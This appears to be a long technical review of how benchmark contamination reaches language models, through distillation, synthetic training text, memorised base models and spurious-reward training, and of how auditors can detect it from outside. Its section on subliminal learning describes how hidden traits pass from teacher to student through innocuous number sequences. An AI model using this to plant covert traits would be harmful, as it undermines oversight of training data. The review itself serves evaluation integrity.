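Both Llama teachers scored 100% on GPQA-Diamond, and their students scored 5 to 14 points above guessing. The leak may account for only part of that margin, because Mansurov and colleagues give no score for a Llama student with a clean teacher, and an uncontaminated Llama may well do better than guessing. In the pairing closest to ordinary distillation, with an 8-billion-parameter teacher and a 1-billion-parameter student, the student trained on MedMCQA scored about two standard errors above guessing.

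The table does not show how model size or design affects the leak, because the training settings also differed. The two-layer BERT student with a two-layer teacher used a learning rate 50 times higher than the other BERT students, larger batches, and a third as many passes through the data.

Two other features of the study limit how far its results apply to real models. First, all the tests were multiple choice, so a student only had to pick one of a few options. The study did not test whether a student can inherit a memorised proof or program, which requires many correct tokens in a row. Second, each teacher trained on the test itself until it had almost memorised it, which is far heavier contamination than is likely to happen by accident. A real teacher's training data might contain a few copies of a test among trillions of tokens, and later training may have erased much of their effect.

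For researchers who unknowingly distil from a contaminated teacher, the study mainly shows that a clean dataset is not enough to keep contamination from affecting a student's scores. A team can choose a respected dataset, confirm that it contains no test questions, and train a student with a teacher whose training data are secret. If the student's score rises, the team will naturally credit its training method, even though part of the gain may have come from the teacher's training on test questions.

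### When test data are a tiny share of the teacher's training

Search is a more realistic setting for testing small leaks, because developers often distil large ranking models into faster ones. In *Training on the Test Model*, Kalal, Parry and MacAvaney (2024) trained pairs of teachers to rank documents by their relevance to a query. The teachers in each pair had the same design and training, except that one also trained on examples made from a test collection. These were less than 0.1% of its training examples. Students then learned from each teacher's judgements.

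The main measure, nDCG@10, scores the first ten results from 0 to 1 and gives more credit for relevant documents near the top. The table compares students of clean and contaminated teachers on three test collections. TREC COVID contains medical queries about COVID-19, while the other two contain web searches, like the rest of the training data.

| What the student learned from | TREC COVID, clean → contaminated | Deep Learning 2019, clean → contaminated | Deep Learning 2020, clean → contaminated |
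|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between the teacher's scores | 0.610 → 0.690 | 0.712 → 0.728 | 0.719 → 0.719 |
| The teacher's distribution of scores | 0.606 → 0.657 | 0.704 → 0.707 | 0.704 → 0.713 |
| Only the order of the teacher's results | 0.604 → 0.718 | 0.698 → 0.715 | 0.705 → 0.686 |

The gains on TREC COVID are clear, but those on the 2019 collection are small and the 2020 results are mixed. These two web collections have only 43 and 52 queries, so small differences between students mean little. Kalal and colleagues mark some results as statistically significant, but their tests compare each student with the clean teacher. A comparison with the clean teacher's student would be more relevant here.

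A student scored 0.606 on TREC COVID when its teacher was clean and 0.657 when its teacher had trained on TREC COVID. When the teacher had trained on the 2019 or 2020 collection instead, the student scored 0.612 or 0.623 respectively, so most of the gain depended on which test had leaked. This pattern did not hold for the 2019 collection, on which a student scored higher when its teacher had trained on TREC COVID (0.717) than when its teacher had trained on the 2019 collection itself (0.707).

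Part of the COVID gain could be real skill. The leaked examples were the only ones about COVID-19 that Kalal and colleagues deliberately added to the teacher's training, and they may have helped it with medical queries in general. But when the teacher was contaminated, the students' mean average precision on TREC COVID, which measures the quality of a longer list of results, fell from about 0.16 to 0.09 for all three kinds of student in the table. A model that had simply become better at medical search should not have lost so much. Testing the students on new COVID-19 queries would settle how much of the gain was inflation.

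Students that saw only the order of the teacher's results gained the most. That order is often all researchers have when they distil from a closed model. These students also trained with more examples per query and fewer steps than the others, so it is unclear whether the order itself passes on more contamination. Their gain still shows that withholding a teacher's scores does not prevent contamination from reaching the student.

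### Generated answers and number sequences

Most developers who use a closed model as a teacher train the student on its written answers. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a student can gain benchmark knowledge from such answers when they are unrelated to the benchmark.

The experiment used two teachers, from the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 model families, fine-tuned on the 448 questions of GPQA's main set. That set includes all 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, on which the fine-tuned teachers scored 56.6% and 64.7%. Each teacher produced two datasets of 3,000 examples. One contained its answers to open questions from Dolly, a public collection of prompts, and the other its continuations of random number sequences. Some students trained on the text, and others trained to match the teacher's probabilities for it. No GPQA question,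 option or answer appeared in either dataset.

The table gives the students' scores on GPQA-Diamond. In the last row, the teacher was an ordinary Qwen3 model that the researchers had not trained on GPQA.

| Student | Before distillation | Number text | Number probabilities | Dolly text | Dolly probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 24.2% | 27.3% | 26.3% | 27.3% | 29.8% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 26.3% | 29.8% | 29.3% | 31.3% | 29.8% |
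| Gemma 4B | 29.3% | 31.3% | 28.8% | 35.9% | 35.9% |
| Gemma 2B | 25.3% | 29.3% | 28.3% | 29.8% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, clean teacher | 26.3% | 28.3% | 28.3% | 26.3% | 25.8% |

Mansurov and colleagues conclude that benchmark knowledge passed through all four channels. Fifteen of the 16 scores with contaminated teachers rose, but each came from a single training run, and most of the gains are about the size of the standard error. The 16 comparisons also reuse four starting scores. One of those, 24.2%, is lower than random guessing would give, so almost any further training might have raised it.

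The clean teacher is a better comparison, although the researchers tried it with only one student. With number sequences, the contaminated teacher's advantage was two or three questions out of 198, which is no evidence of a leak. With Dolly text it was ten questions, or 5 points. A difference of ten reaches two standard errors only if there were at most 25 questions that one student got right and the other got wrong (10/√25 = 2). Models that score this close to guessing may well differ on more. The result is therefore suggestive at best, and repeating it with several random seeds would help a great deal.

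The study's clearer gains were on ARC-Challenge, the harder set of school science questions. They were not contamination, because the researchers trained the teachers only on the training split and tested the students on the separate test split. The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 student rose from 50.0% to 56.3% with number sequences and to 57.3% with Dolly text. With a clean teacher, it scored 47.4% and 49.2%, respectively. Chance is a less likely explanation here than for GPQA-Diamond, because ARC's test split is several times larger.

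These ARC results show that a teacher's training on a task can affect a student through unrelated text, but the students may have learned only how to handle the answer format. The teachers had learned to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter, and the evaluation compared the probabilities that each student gave to the letters. A student that inherited this skill could score higher without learning any new science. The clean teacher had no such training, so the control cannot rule this out. A control teacher trained on unrelated multiple-choice questions could separate the effect of the format from that of science knowledge.

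The Gemma students' scores hardly changed on ARC. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that these students had little room to improve. This is reasonable for the larger one, which started at 89.4%, but less so for the smaller one, which started at 77.8%, since the larger Qwen3 student started at 73.7% and gained 3 to 4 points.

### How much of a teacher's memory a student inherits

Two studies of memorised text suggest different conclusions. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter teacher on a million web passages. They then trained 1.4-billion-parameter models directly on the passages, on the teacher's probabilities for them, or on the teacher's continuations of the passages' openings. They counted a passage as memorised if a model, given 50 tokens from it, could reproduce the next 50 exactly.

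The directly trained model memorised 0.17% of the passages, while each distilled student memorised 0.07%. The teacher had memorised 1,955 passages that the directly trained model had not. The student that learned from the teacher's probabilities memorised only 18 of them, and the student that learned from its generated text memorised 50. Borkar and colleagues think learning from the teacher's probabilities reduces memorisation because a small model that cannot predict a passage confidently can learn less certain predictions, whereas ordinary training pushes it towards the exact next token.

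A machine translation study found the opposite. Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, trained students on a teacher's translations and compared the students with models of the same size trained on the original human translations. The students reproduced the original translations 3.4% more often than those models did. Among the translations each model reproduced, the share it could complete after reading at most three-quarters of the source sentence was 57% higher for the students. Yet on average the teachers' output contained only 18.4% of the original translations word for word.

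The two studies differ in task, model design and measure, so both results could be right. Neither shows how much a benchmark score would rise. Reproducing fifty exact tokens is a demanding standard, but a student can answer a multiple-choice question correctly with only a slight preference for the right letter, so it could inherit almost none of a teacher's memorised text and still gain several points. In both studies, the students also trained on the original passages, their openings or the source sentences. This is closer to training a student on test questions with teacher-written answers, which an overlap search might find.

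### Subliminal learning and the shared base model

A teacher model can pass on knowledge in words whenever it writes about a test's subject. It is harder to explain how a list of numbers could carry anything useful for a science exam. The best-known precedent is subliminal learning, an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. They told a teacher model to love a particular animal, had it continue number sequences, and removed any output that was not a plain list of numbers. A student trained on the lists often came to prefer the same animal. The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student started from the same base model.

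Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose a mechanism. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers measured how the instruction to love an animal changes them:

v_teacher = average of (activations with the instruction − activations with a neutral instruction)

This difference is a steering vector. Adding it to an ordinary model's activations gives that model much the same preference for the animal. It also slightly changes which numbers the model writes, in ways that depend on that model's weights. Removing every mention of the animal from the data does not remove these changes. A student with the same base model can predict the numbers better if its own activations move in the same direction, and that shift also gives the student the preference.

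The experiments support much of this account. When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from a teacher while it generated numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. In one Qwen model, preferences for animals whose vectors had no effect on an ordinary model's preferences did not transfer to students either. The account also explains why the teacher and student need a shared base. A vector that expresses love of cats in Qwen changes Qwen's numbers in a way specific to Qwen, so copying it does little to help a model with different weights predict those numbers. An OLMo model steered with its own version of a trait became worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen had written under the same trait.

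The same mechanism probably does not explain the GPQA and ARC results. Blank and colleagues found no transfer of preferences in any of three models when they updated all of the student's weights. Preferences transferred only with LoRA, a method that uses fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, also found that the effect disappears with full training. Even with LoRA, the effect depended heavily on the size of the addition and on the text around the question. One student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same system prompt (the standing instruction before a conversation) as training, but in 12.9% when the test's system prompt was empty.

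*Selective Transfer* updated all of the students' weights. Half of the students were smaller than their teachers, so their weights differed from the teachers' from the start, and one of these smaller students had the strongest ARC gains. Mansurov and colleagues argue that their results fit the steering-vector account because benchmark training changes a teacher's output at many points. But it is hard to see how a single direction could store the answers to 198 separate questions. Habits such as answering with one letter seem to fit that account better.

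A shared base probably matters less when the student learns from probabilities on varied text, because each example then reveals much more about the teacher, but the evidence is thin. In the search-engine study, students trained by contaminated teachers of a different design scored between 0.672 and 0.685 on TREC COVID, while the clean teacher scored 0.590. Kalal and colleagues report no results for students of that design trained by clean teachers, so it is unknown how much the leak contributed. Choosing a student from another model family may not remove the risk.

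### Why overlap searches miss this, and what would help

Searching the student's training text for overlap with GPQA would have missed the leak in the BERT experiment. The text consisted of ordinary medical questions, and the student gained its knowledge of GPQA from the probabilities the teacher assigned to them. A published copy of the medical dataset would not include those probabilities. Even when the student trains on generated text, as in *Selective Transfer*, each answer or number list can look entirely normal.

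Searching by meaning would not help much either. Mansurov and colleagues compared their two exam datasets with GPQA and found 47 question pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.5 for MedMCQA, but only two for RACE. The two-layer BERT trained on RACE still scored 69.2% on GPQA. Deleting every related question would probably have left much of the leak, since BERT kept nearly half its gain over guessing when the questions and options were random characters.

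An auditor therefore has to examine the teacher. The student's provenance record needs to list the exact version of every model that supplied text or probabilities, and the auditor needs access to those models' training data. If a teacher's developers published checkpoints, the auditor could use the same prompts to distil one student from a checkpoint saved before the leak and another from one saved after it. The difference between the students' scores would also reflect anything else the teacher learned between the two checkpoints, so the checkpoints should be close together. Training the students often takes little compute because they tend to be small. Mansurov and colleagues, for example, trained their BERT and GPT-2 models on a single consumer graphics card.

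They suggest private benchmarks to counter deliberate cheating. To prevent accidental leaks, they recommend teachers trained on known data, such as LLM360's models. When the data are known, a team can search the teacher's training text before distilling and drop any benchmark it finds there from its evaluation. Without this search, contamination can spread even when the data are public. A team that distilled from Olmo 3 before its developers fixed the ZebraLogic leak, for example, could have passed on the effect. A fully open model may also have learned from a closed one, in which case part of its history is unknown.

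Following the recommendation can also lower the student's performance, because the strongest available teacher is often a closed or open-weight model. A team that keeps such a teacher can still protect its results by testing the student on questions written after the teacher's release. The teacher cannot have trained on those questions if the team used the same version of it throughout. Training a second student on the same prompts with a different teacher would also be a useful check, although two teachers with secret data may both have trained on the same test.

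## Open models built on undisclosed data

A developer can publish every document it trained on and still not know everything that went into its model. The K2-V2 team released its mid-training and fine-tuning data, but models from Alibaba, OpenAI and DeepSeek generated much of that text, and those companies have not released their own training data. Other projects start from another company's weights. The first K2-Think was a further-trained version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, so its published datasets covered only the last part of its training.

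### Which models wrote the text

*K2-V2* names the models that generated its main synthetic datasets. Most of Soofi S's English data came from Nvidia's Nemotron collections, and *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) names the generators for several of them. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on another model trained on the older Nemotron-Pretraining-SFT-v1, names the generators for that collection.

| Trained model | Synthetic data | Generator | What the generator did |
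|---|---|---|---|
| K2-V2 | Questions and answers in pretraining | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Wrote them about web pages |
| K2-V2 | Mathematical reasoning in mid-training | Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-120B | Solved over 250 million problems |
| K2-V2 | Nemotron post-training data, used in mid-training | DeepSeek-R1 | Solved mathematics, code and science problems |
| K2-V2 | Examples of over 100 reasoning styles | Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-32B | Responded to real users' queries |
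| K2-V2 | Fine-tuning data | GPT-OSS-120B | Wrote most of the answers |
| Soofi S | Nemotron web text | Qwen3-30B | Rephrased and translated pages |
| Soofi S | Nemotron code from web pages | Phi-4 | Removed clutter |
| Soofi S | Nemotron code from GitHub | Qwen3-32B | Rewrote programs and wrote questions about them |
| Soofi S | Nemotron science questions | Qwen3-235B | Wrote and answered them |
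| Soofi S | Nemotron-Pretraining-SFT-v1 | Qwen3 and DeepSeek models | Wrote questions and solutions |

Every generator in the table is an open-weight model, so outsiders cannot search its full training data. Olmo 3 also uses synthetic text. Droste and colleagues cite two sets in its mid-training mix, TinyMATH and Dolmino Flan, as examples of paraphrased benchmark training data.

The risk depends on how the generator was used. Nvidia used Phi-4 to strip menus and similar clutter from pages, which gave it little opportunity to add anything. Qwen3-30B rewrote pages from 110 snapshots of Common Crawl, producing 2.1 trillion tokens. If one of those pages contained a test question, Qwen3-30B may have turned an easily found copy into a paraphrase, even if it had never memorised the question.

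What a generator model learned in training affects its output most when that output is not closely tied to a source text. For one Nemotron dataset, Qwen3-235B generated difficult graduate-level questions inspired by scientific passages, then answered them without the passages. The dataset's 4.3 million answers therefore depend on what Qwen3 learned in training, which could include benchmark questions and their solutions.

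*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports a gain that is hard to interpret. Nvidia generated new questions modelled on the training splits of many public benchmarks and excluded the test splits. In a trial run of 100 billion tokens, adding these questions raised the GPQA score from 30.8% to 41.9%, while the scores for MMLU-Pro, code and commonsense each rose by less than 2 points. GPQA has no training split, so under Nvidia's rule none of its questions should have been used to generate new ones. If the rule held, the gain could reflect useful practice in science, familiarity with the answer format, or something the generator had memorised about GPQA, and the score alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

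### The limits of a teacher with known data

Mansurov and colleagues recommended LLM360's models as teachers because their training data are known. A team that distils from one of these models, K2-V2, can search its training text for test questions. The search would find direct copies, but Qwen3, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-R1 generated part of that text, and the search could not show what they had memorised beforehand.

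The team could instead use an earlier K2-V2 checkpoint as the teacher. By the end of pretraining, the K2-V2 team had itself used only one model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, to write training text, and most of the words in that text came from the original web pages. But that checkpoint would be a poor teacher. It scored 26.3% on GPQA-Diamond and 0% on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, compared with 55.1% and 46.9% after mid-training. K2-V2 gained most of the ability that makes it worth learning from in the same stages that added text from models with undisclosed training data.

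AIME 2025 problems could have influenced K2-V2 even though its main pretraining sources end in 2024, before the competition in February 2025. Qwen3 and GPT-OSS-120B, which wrote solutions for K2-V2, came out in April and August 2025, so either could have trained on the problems first. To rule out this kind of contamination, a test has to be newer than every model in the chain, including the ones that generated training data.

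Most of the datasets in the table can be traced back only one or two steps. An auditor can trace Soofi S to a Nemotron dataset and from there to Qwen3, but no further. Prompts are often easier to trace than answers. For one group of mathematics and code examples, for instance, Nvidia lists the public collections that supplied the prompts, but the answers came from DeepSeek-R1.

Teacher models with known training data are still worth using because they let a team rule out the simplest leaks. But they do not guarantee an uncontaminated student unless the models that wrote the teacher's training text also have known data. Licences encourage developers to record which models wrote that text. According to *EngGPT2*, anyone who distributes a model trained on Nemotron-Pretraining-SFT-v1 must comply with the Qwen and DeepSeek licences.

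### What Qwen2.5 had memorised

A project that starts from open weights inherits everything the base model learned. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether Qwen2.5 had memorized benchmark questions. They gave the model the first part of a question and let it continue. If it reproduced the rest word for word, it had probably seen the question in training.

A problem in MATH-500, a public set of 500 competition mathematics problems, asks for how many positive integers n > 1 the number 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. Given only its opening words, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B continued with a different question, about divisors.

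The table shows how often each model exactly reproduced the remaining 40% of a question after reading the first 60%.

| Benchmark | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
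| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last two benchmarks are newer than Qwen2.5, which could not complete any of their questions. It correctly answered 53.6% of the shortened MATH-500 questions but only 2.0% of the shortened LiveMathBench ones. Llama scored 2.4% and 1.0% on the same two sets. Skill at mathematics cannot explain this pattern, because a solver needs the whole question. Minerva Math is also older than Qwen2.5, yet the model had memorised almost none of it, so a benchmark's age alone does not show whether a model has memorised it.

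This is strong evidence that MATH-500 questions were in Qwen2.5's training data, but it doesn't show how they got there. Wu and colleagues suspect the questions came from web copies with worked solutions, since the model's continuations often included coherent reasoning. The evidence also doesn't show how much the leak raised the model's ordinary score, because the model might have solved many of the memorised problems anyway.

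Wu and colleagues report similar memorisation in Qwen3. This makes the concern about synthetic text more concrete, because Qwen3 models generated much of the data for K2-V2 and Soofi S.

### Why random rewards seemed to work

The memorisation in Qwen2.5 became important because of a surprising result in reinforcement learning. The usual method compares several answers to the same problem and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) assigned rewards at random instead of for correct answers. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way still raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points from rewarding correct answers.

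If random rewards could teach reasoning, training would hardly require correct answers. Other researchers had reported large gains on Qwen2.5 from weak reward signals, such as the model's confidence or its agreement with its own most common answer. Wu and colleagues reproduced the random-reward gain on MATH-500 and then tried the method on problems that Qwen2.5 could not have seen.

RandomCalculation is a benchmark of arithmetic expressions that a program generates from whole numbers up to 100 and from their fractions, squares and cubes. It has 1,000 problems at each length from 1 to 20 steps. The reinforcement-learning experiments used the 5-step and 10-step problems, with 700 of each for training and 300 for validation.

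Many of the answers are long decimals that the model rarely gets exactly right, so the researchers gave partial credit. If the model's answer is *a* and the correct answer is *b*, the reward is

r = 1 − 0.5·min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5·min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. An answer of 100.2 when the correct value is 100 earns 1 − 0.1 − 0.001 = 0.899.

The results depended on the type of reward:

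- **Correct rewards** produced steady improvement. Qwen2.5-Math-7B eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model.
- **Random rewards** made training unstable. There were small gains at most on 5-step problems, and these faded on 10-step problems.
- **Inverted rewards**, which favoured wrong answers, quickly ruined the model's performance.

Much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 from reinforcement learning only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to the score it got when given the questions as plain text. The model scored much lower when the researchers wrapped the questions in its official chat format. Shao's team later found a similar effect from changing the prompt. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, an irrelevant prompt improved the same model's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over Qwen's default prompt, with no training.

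Both teams now reject the idea that random rewards teach a model to reason, but they disagree about what the training brings out. The February 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* warns that gains from random rewards on Qwen "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

### Memory or habit

Shao and colleagues think random rewards strengthen habits the model already has. Qwen2.5-Math often writes Python code as part of its reasoning, although nothing runs the code. With spurious rewards, the share of answers containing code rose from 65% to over 90%. If answers with code are more often correct, the score rises as the model writes code more often. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 usually gained little, which would make sense if they lacked an equally useful habit.

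Shao and colleagues attribute the strengthening effect of random rewards to clipping, a rule that limits how far an update can move a token's probability, for instance to within 20% of its old value. Random rewards should push each probability up as often as down, but once a probability leaves the allowed range, only pushes back towards that range count.

Wu and colleagues show how this affects likely tokens. A token with a probability of 50% has a range of 40% to 60%, and can drift out at either end. A token at 85% has a range of 68% to 102%. Since a probability can't exceed 100%, this token can leave its range only by falling below it, and it is then pushed back up. On average, likely tokens become more likely. This would strengthen either a memorised answer or a habit of writing code, so it is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

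The results on RandomCalculation support the memory explanation, but less decisively than Wu and colleagues suggest. They argue that if Qwen's mathematical strength were responsible, random rewards should also have helped on clean problems. But these problems consist of long decimal arithmetic, and writing code without running it may not help much with that. A small gain could therefore also be consistent with the habit explanation. Wu and colleagues also found that Qwen's answers changed less during training on MATH-500 than on RandomCalculation. This was also true with correct rewards, so it may only reflect the difference between the two kinds of problem.

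Better tests would keep the type of problem the same:

- Researchers could divide MATH-500 into the 273 questions that Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed word for word and the other 227. If memory explains the gain, it should be concentrated in the first group. They would need to match the groups for difficulty.
- They could write new problems in the style of MATH-500. A useful habit should help with these as well, while memorised answers should not.
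- They could train two copies of a fully open model, one with MATH-500 in its data and one without, and then give both random rewards. This would be the most convincing test because everything else would be the same.

There is some evidence of the second kind. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, notes that the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025. That fits the memory explanation, but AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, and they are harder than most of those in MATH-500.

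The review also describes a third position, that stronger models can benefit from random rewards without contamination and that the clipping effect is too small to explain the gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) defends this view with experiments on DeepScaleR, whose problems come from AMC, AIME, Omni-MATH and a collection called Still. It argues that these problems are clean because none of the collections appears among the listed training sources for Qwen2.5-Math. This is weak evidence, because the model could have seen copies of the problems on the web, and Wu and colleagues found that it could complete many questions from AMC and AIME 2024.

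*Checking the Checkers* considers the question open, since the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. But the evidence that Qwen2.5 had memorised MATH-500 comes from the completion test, so it would stand even if random rewards worked entirely through habits.

### Fully open bases as a control

Experiments like these prompted Ettinger and colleagues to warn about secret mid-training data. Reinforcement learning on a base model such as Olmo 3 avoids part of the problem, because researchers can search its earlier training data for the test questions before interpreting a gain in test scores.

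A base model trained on open data can still be contaminated with benchmark questions. The K2-V2 team tested four models for memorisation of AIME questions by giving them the preceding sentences and checking whether they could reproduce the next sentence exactly.

| Model | AIME 2024 sentences reproduced | AIME 2025 sentences reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| K2-V2 | 23.3% | 14.4% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 37.8% | 14.5% |
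| Qwen2.5 72B | 42.0% | 23.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.8% | 9.9% |

Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 both came out before AIME 2025, so their scores in the last column must come from sentences that are easy to guess, such as the standard instruction at the end of many AIME problems that turns the answer into a single number. The difference between the 2024 and 2025 scores is more informative. It is about 23 points for Olmo 3, 19 for Qwen2.5, 9 for K2-V2 and zero for Llama 3.1. By this measure, Olmo 3 had memorised at least as much of AIME 2024 as Qwen2.5. An auditor can search Olmo 3's training data for copies of the problems, which is its advantage as a control.

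A gain from random rewards is also not a reliable sign of contamination. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a checkpoint of OLMo 2 with rewards from coin tosses. Each training prompt contained an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, followed by random tokens in place of the problem. Accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Because the prompts contained no real problems, they could not have led the model to recall particular answers. The instruction more likely drew out the model's existing ability to solve problems in the requested format.

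The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests that models can make such gains without Qwen's memorisation. This result also complicates the earlier finding that OLMo 2 and Llama gain little, since the outcome seems to depend on the checkpoint and prompt as well as the model family.

### Why K2 Think changed its base

MBZUAI built K2 Think V2 on the instruction-tuned version of K2-V2 instead of Qwen2.5. It cited sovereignty, saying it wanted a model that was open from pretraining to the final stage and used only data its own institute had curated. The announcement does not mention memorisation in Qwen2.5, but the K2-V2 report gives a related scientific reason for publishing a base model's data. K2-V2's developers suspect that unknown material in base models' pretraining data explains why reinforcement-learning results vary so much between studies.

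The change makes K2 Think much easier to audit. An outsider investigating a suspicious score can now trace a question from K2-V2's pretraining corpus through its later training stages to the reinforcement-learning data. The team also removed problems already used to fine-tune K2-V2 from the reinforcement-learning data, which should reduce the overlap between the two stages.

According to MBZUAI, K2-V2 nearly matched the original K2-Think before any further reinforcement learning. Few teams could afford to build a model this way, since K2-V2 required pretraining a large model on about 12 trillion tokens.

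The institute chose the data for K2 Think V2, but Qwen2.5, Qwen3, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-R1 generated part of it, and the reinforcement-learning set now includes science questions from a Nemotron collection. K2 Think V2 no longer contains Qwen2.5's weights, but it may still have learned, from text Qwen2.5 generated, some of what that model had memorised.

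## Testing a closed model for contamination from outside

An auditor of a closed model cannot search its training text or compare its checkpoints. The auditor can only send inputs to the provider's service and study the outputs. Some services return the probability of each token, and others return only text. After a provider withdraws a model, the auditor may have only the model's published scores to examine.

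| What the auditor can get | Test | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Compare a benchmark's published order with shuffled orders | Leaks that did not preserve the order |
| Token probabilities | Check whether a text is unusually predictable | Text that the model trained on only once or twice |
| Token probabilities | Check whether one test item makes another more predictable | The difference between the test and similar data |
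| Text only | Get the model to reproduce questions or answers | Leaks that raise scores without exact recall |
| Scores only | Compare an old test with a new one of the same kind | Leaks that raise both scores |

The first three tests need the model's probabilities for text that the auditor supplies, so they do not work if the service returns probabilities only for the model's own answers. Researchers developed these tests on open models because they can check whether a test works only if they know what the model was trained on.

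### Published order and shuffled order

A benchmark is usually a file of questions in a fixed order, and the order usually means nothing. A model that never trained on the file has no reason to find the published order more probable than any other. A model that trained on several copies may have learned which question follows which. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test:

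1. Join the questions in their published order and record the probability that the model gives to the whole text.
2. Shuffle the questions *m* times and do the same for each shuffled version.
3. Count the shuffled versions that the model finds more probable than the published one, and call this number *b*.

The p-value is

p = (*b* + 1) / (*m* + 1)

If the model never trained on the file, the published order is equally likely to take any rank among the *m* + 1 versions. A p-value of 0.05 or lower then occurs at most 5% of the time. If two of 99 shuffles score higher than the published order, p = 3/100 = 0.03.

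With *m* shuffles, the p-value cannot fall below 1/(*m* + 1), so the minimum with 99 shuffles is 0.01. An auditor who tests many models on many benchmarks needs much lower p-values to avoid false alarms, and each extra shuffle requires running the model over the whole benchmark again.

Oren and colleagues therefore designed a version that needs less computation. It divides the file into blocks of consecutive questions and shuffles only within each block. For each block, it subtracts the average log probability of the shuffled versions from that of the published version. These differences should average about zero for an uncontaminated model, and a t-test checks whether they do. The p-value has no fixed minimum because it depends on how consistent the differences are across blocks.

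To see how many copies the test needs to detect contamination, the team trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 20.2 billion tokens that included ten test sets, each repeated between 1 and 100 times. The table shows five of these test sets.

| Test set | Copies in training | p-value, whole file | p-value, blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 1 | 0.099 | 0.156 |
| HellaSwag | 1 | 0.485 | 0.478 |
| OpenbookQA | 1 | 0.544 | 0.462 |
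| MNLI | 10 | 0.009 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| TruthfulQA | 10 | 0.009 | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |

The value 0.009 is about the lowest that 100 shuffles can produce. Neither version detected a test set that appeared only once. In further runs, the block version detected some test sets that appeared twice, though the detection threshold was around four copies.

The test gives false alarms if the published order carries information. Some files put near-identical questions next to each other or number their items, and any good language model will assign that order a higher probability. At least 14 of MMLU's 57 subject files seem to have this problem. The team identified them by running the test on two models that could not have trained on MMLU: GPT-2, which predates the benchmark, and BioMedLM, which trained only on medical papers. Benchmark creators can prevent the problem by shuffling their questions before publication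 and saying so.

The ordering test also misses any leak that doesn't preserve the order of the benchmark's questions. It would probably have missed the GPQA questions that the Soofi S team paraphrased and scattered through its annealing data, as well as K2-Think's olympiad problems, which came from collections that mixed several sources.

Oren and colleagues applied the test to Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL and found little evidence of contamination. The lowest of 31 p-values was 0.001, for Mistral on the easy version of ARC. This is only suggestive, because even if all four models were clean, there would be about a 3% chance of at least one result that low (1 − 0.999³¹). The high p-values make it unlikely that a model trained on many copies of the benchmark file in order, but they do not rule out any other kind of leak.

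### Is the text unusually predictable?

Membership inference can work on a single text. The simplest version uses the model's loss on the text, here the average of −log *p* over its tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token. Training lowers the loss on the training data, so a low loss is some evidence that the model trained on the text.

But a text can also have a low loss because it is simple or full of stock phrases. Some methods correct for this by subtracting the loss under another model, or by dividing by the text's compressed size. Another variant, Min-K%, uses only the least probable tokens, since an unfamiliar text usually contains at least a few to which the model gives very low probability.

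In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan, Suri and colleagues tested five membership inference attacks on Pythia, a family of models trained on the Pile. They measured AUC, the chance that an attack ranks a random training text above a random unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the five attacks scored between 0.511 and 0.558 on the Pile as a whole. Code from GitHub was the only type of text on which any attack exceeded 0.6.

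The team gives two main reasons for these poor results. First, a large model usually trains on each text about once, among hundreds of billions of other tokens, so each text leaves little trace. Detection improved with each additional pass a model made through the same data. Second, unseen text is hard to distinguish from training text because the two overlap. On average, an unseen Wikipedia passage shared 32.5% of its seven-word runs with the training data.

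Earlier studies reported much better results, but Duan and colleagues think this was largely because the unseen texts in those studies were newer than the training texts. A method could therefore score well by picking up on new topics and names. Duan and colleagues also found that changing a few tokens in a training text was enough to make the methods classify it as unseen. This is a serious weakness for detecting contamination, because training on a paraphrased test question can still raise a model's score.

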